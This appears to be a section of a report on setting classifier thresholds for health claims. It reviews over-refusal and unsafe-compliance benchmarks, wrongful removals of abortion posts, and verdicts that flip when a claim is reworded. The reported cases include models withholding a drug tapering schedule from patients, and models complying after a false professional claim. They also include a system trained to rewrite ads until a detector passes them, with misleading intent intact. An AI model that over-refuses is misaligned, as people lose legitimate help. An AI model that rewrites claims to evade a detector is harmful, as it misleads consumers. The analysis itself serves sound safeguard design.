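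Opponents feared the loss of truthful information. The FDA replied that sellers could still submit a disease claim for review. That is legally correct, but the agency's own cost estimate assumed that companies would change their labels instead, because approval or authorization costs far more. In practice, a true disease claim would therefore usually disappear from the label.

The FDA put the direct cost of complying with the rule at about $3.73 million, or up to $10.35 million under its worst-case assumptions. It could not quantify the health benefits or the lost sales. So the rulemaking gives good reasons to worry about both errors, but it doesn't provide a ratio to put into the formula.

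A builder has to choose the ratio, and one ratio won't suit every claim. Wrongly passing "shrinks tumors" could lead to a death, while wrongly passing a claim about frequent heartburn will usually do less damage. If the builder treats a wrong pass as 99 times as bad as a wrong block for cancer claims and 3 times as bad for heartburn claims, the thresholds are 0.01 and 0.25. A wrong block mostly hurts the seller and a wrong pass mostly hurts the customer, so a seller who considers only its own losses will set the threshold too high.

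### How often AI systems make each error on health questions

Most available measurements are of chat assistants, which can refuse a harmless question (over-refusal) or give a harmful answer (unsafe compliance). These errors correspond to over-blocking and under-blocking, although a refusal comes from the assistant itself rather than from a separate classifier.

An early test, XSTest, used 250 handwritten safe prompts that sounded dangerous, for example because of a figure of speech. *OR-Bench* (2024) expanded this to 80,000 prompts and tested 32 models. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes OR-Bench's results as showing that safer models also refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.878.

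More recent work doesn't show such a close connection. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The difference may come partly from how they measured safety. They counted a harmless reply to a harmful prompt as safe, so a model could do well without refusing. Their results on OR-Bench prompts include every combination of the two errors:

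| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

These are small, older models, and the prompts were not specifically about health. But the table shows that a model can make few errors of both kinds, or many. The trade-off in the threshold formula applies to a single classifier with fixed scores, and a better classifier can reduce both errors on clear cases. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) similarly found almost no correlation among 72 models that gave commands to a care robot. The models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions.

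The most alarming refusal rates for health questions come from Zhang and colleagues' hardest test set, 1,000 harmless prompts that at least ten of 30 models had refused in a preliminary test. GPT-5 refused 66.8% of them, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1% and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. Selecting prompts this way made high rates likely, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models refuse ordinary health questions.

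Some of the prompts are not obviously harmless either. One asks for a way to present the colors in skin images to support "an illusory melanocytic story", which sounds like a request to fake evidence about a mole. Fifteen models refused it. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt if at least four of seven moderation models classified it as harmless, even if the other three did not. Some of the measured over-refusal may therefore be disagreement about what counts as harmful.

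Outright refusals have become rare in more natural conversations. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 models refused none. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in 1,600 sampled answers to medical questions, even though some questions were potentially hazardous.

A model with a low refusal rate can still leave out information the person needs. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores this kind of omission separately from harmful advice. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, can't find a doctor to prescribe more, and asks how to taper off safely. Claude Opus warned about the danger of stopping suddenly but refused to give a tapering schedule in all five graded answers. When the question came from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule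 in all five.

An independent AI judge scored omissions in the models' answers on a scale from 0 to 4. Across the five models that Gringras could compare, answers to patients scored 0.22 points worse than answers to doctors. Gringras chose scenarios that had already triggered caution in several models, so the gap is probably smaller for everyday questions. The paired questions also differed in more than the speaker's job.

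The same judge found no omission harm in 87% of the answers that a more detailed evaluation had marked as harmful omissions. Gringras attributes this to the scoring instructions, which give a low harm score to any answer that refers the user to usable help, whatever it leaves out. Measured over-blocking can therefore depend on how the evaluation defines it.

Models also still comply with some unsafe requests. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), no tested model consistently refused risky requests about eating disorders. When a prompt falsely claimed the user was a professional, a Qwen model became much more compliant, while a Gemma model still mostly refused. A builder who responds to complaints about over-blocking by relaxing a rule for professionals has to expect some users to lie about being one.

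### Lawful health posts that platforms removed

Social media platforms have made similar errors with information about abortion. In January 2025, posts by Aid Access, an online abortion provider, were blurred or failed to load on Instagram. The 19th (2025) reported that Instagram restored some the next day and removed others. Cosmo.ph (2025) reported that Meta, which owns Instagram, mistakenly suspended the advertising account of Plan C, a campaign that provides information about abortion pills. Instagram also removed five of Plan C's educational posts within 24 hours under its policy on prescription drugs.

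A post that explains a drug and a post that illegally sells it may use many of the same words, so this policy creates the same difficulty as a medicine test for supplements. Thomas (2025), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), notes that Meta's published standards hardly mention abortion. Reviewers will find little guidance there. But unclear rules may not explain every removal. Buckley (2025), also for EFF, notes that Meta has publicly said it wants to allow reliable information about health services and has admitted to over-enforcement.

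Nobody outside the platforms knows how common these errors are. In an Associated Press story, Ortutay (2025) reported complaints from Latin America and the United States that platforms removed posts about abortion even where it is legal. According to WIND's copy of the story, *Abortion advocates raise alarm about social platforms removing posts in apparent overreach*, EFF had collected close to 100 examples. EFF didn't ask for a random sample or a count of the posts that stayed up, so the examples show that wrongful removals happen but not how often.

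Meta's own figures suggest that relaxing moderation can reduce mistaken removals. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that these fell by half in the first half of 2025, after Meta relaxed its moderation, while the amount of prohibited content stayed about the same in most areas. But total removals also fell by as much as 50%, so the share of removals that were mistaken may not have changed.

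### Why near-identical outputs get different verdicts

A threshold turns a small difference in score into opposite actions. If two versions of a borderline sentence score 0.09 and 0.11, a threshold of 0.1 passes the first and blocks the second. A seller who sees both results will reasonably conclude that the system is arbitrary.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) reworded responses and measured how often six open safety classifiers changed their verdicts, using a threshold of 0.5. Among responses that first scored between 0.25 and 0.75, at least one rewording changed the verdict for 24% to 83%, depending on the classifier. Among responses that first scored as confidently safe, the figure was below 1%.

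Confidently unsafe responses were much less stable, with 36% to 75% changing to "safe" after at least one rewording. Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning, because a small language model both wrote and checked them. The responses also came from a hate speech dataset, so the rates may not carry over to health claims.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each classifier to give all versions of a response similar scores. This reduced the variation by about 58% and raised accuracy slightly. A simpler method, which trained the classifier toward the versions' average score, often produced even fewer changed verdicts but lowered accuracy. This method pushed scores toward "safe", so the classifier became more consistent partly by under-blocking.

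For borderline supplement claims, this training could ensure that every version of the blood sugar line gets the same verdict, but it couldn't determine which verdict is right.

Inconsistency also leads to under-blocking when a tool can reword a blocked claim and try again. Suppose the classifier has an 80% chance of blocking each version of a prohibited claim, independently of the others. The chance that it blocks five in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the tool has a 67% chance of getting at least one version through. The builder can limit the number of attempts or send a page to a person after two blocked attempts.

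### Rewriting a claim until it passes

*R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese internet company Tencent built to rewrite rejected video ads. Its training rewarded rewrites that passed the company's violation detector, changed few sentences, and stayed fluent and close to the ad's original meaning. On a test set of 1,000 ads, 85.5% of the rewrites complied with the rules, and 81.0% both complied and kept the meaning. In a live test, advertisers accepted the system's rewrites 21% more often than those of a version without the reward training.

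It did best on superlatives, where 98.9% of its rewrites complied, and worst on misleading exaggeration, at 76.2%. Changing "the best cream" to "a popular cream" removes the violation and keeps the advertiser's purpose. But if an ad misleads people, a rewrite that keeps its meaning may mislead them too.

Disease claims pose the same problem as the exaggerations. A tool that has to preserve the intent of "prevents heart attacks" while passing the classifier will probably produce "supports heart health", which still leads many shoppers to expect fewer heart attacks. Passing the new phrase is correct under the FDA's criteria, but it is under-blocking if the company's policy is to prevent the false belief, and the classifier's pass rate won't show the problem. Chen and colleagues did not measure what viewers believed after seeing the rewritten ads.

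The builder can test this by showing one group the blocked claim, another the rewrite and a third a label with no claim. The builder can also give the rewriting model the evidence for a permitted function instead of the blocked sentence, so that the model has no prohibited meaning to preserve.

### Which remedies reduce which errors

A clearer definition can remove more errors than a better model if many borderline outputs raise the same question. In the FDA's rulemaking, cholesterol claims accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 4.81% of products that the agency thought might need new labels, so one decision about cholesterol settled most of the doubtful cases.

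Suppose a new definition settles 600 of the 1,000 borderline outputs in the example, half as allowed and half as prohibited, and the classifier then handles them as well as other clear cases. Total errors fall from 605 to 320, whereas eliminating every error on the original clear cases would still leave 500. This improvement requires the definition to match the authority's reading. If a company invents its own definition, the classifier will apply it consistently but may be wrong about all 600 outputs.

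Definitions can also prevent mistakes on clear cases. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic assistant that must not recommend drug doses. A filter that looked only for doses would block ordinary patient histories, such as a note that someone received 500 mg of an antibiotic that morning. The developers therefore made the filter block only when it finds both a hazardous term and wording that asks for something. It made no errors on 21 test questions, but with so few, the true error rate could still be as high as 13%. Supplement sellers imply claims in too many ways for two word lists to cover, but a similar rule could separate drug warnings from claims.

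Human review helps with borderline outputs only if the system sends the right cases and the reviewer knows the answer or can get it from someone with authority. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of models that check cancer treatment recommendations, includes a middle label for recommendations that need expert review, but found that models tend to choose one of the outer labels instead. A builder who adds "send to a person" to a specification should check that the classifier ever uses it, and may do better to select cases where several models disagree.

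A precedent file keeps the answers reviewers obtain. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes an early version, in which a language model reads a moderator's past decisions and first judges whether each is relevant to the new comment. In the newer *Case as Judge* system, each stored case includes the reason for the decision and its own similarity threshold, which sets how close a new output must be for the case to apply. A ruling on "cures cancer" could apply broadly, but one on "supports your body's natural GLP-1 response" should apply only to close matches, because the phrase's meaning depends on "GLP-1", a term that a drug made famous.

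Precedents make similar outputs more likely to get the same verdict and save reviewers from deciding the same question repeatedly. But a mistaken precedent leads to the same mistake in later decisions until someone corrects it. Each entry should therefore name the person who made the decision and include the whole page, so that if the FDA later disagrees, the company can find every output judged by that precedent.

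Appeals can correct wrong blocks. They also affect the threshold, because a wrong block that a person reverses within an hour does less harm than a permanent one. This lowers C_over and justifies blocking more readily, but only if people appeal and their appeals get a proper hearing. Thomas reports that an abortion hotline failed to get many of its posts restored even after further review. Running the same classifier again will usually give the same answer, so an appeal about a disputed rule needs to reach someone who can interpret or change the rule.

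Almost nobody appeals when the classifier wrongly passes a claim. The seller is happy with the result, and the customer doesn't know the system should have blocked the claim. If a builder adjusts the classifier only in response to successful appeals, every correction will make it more permissive, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the outputs that passed.
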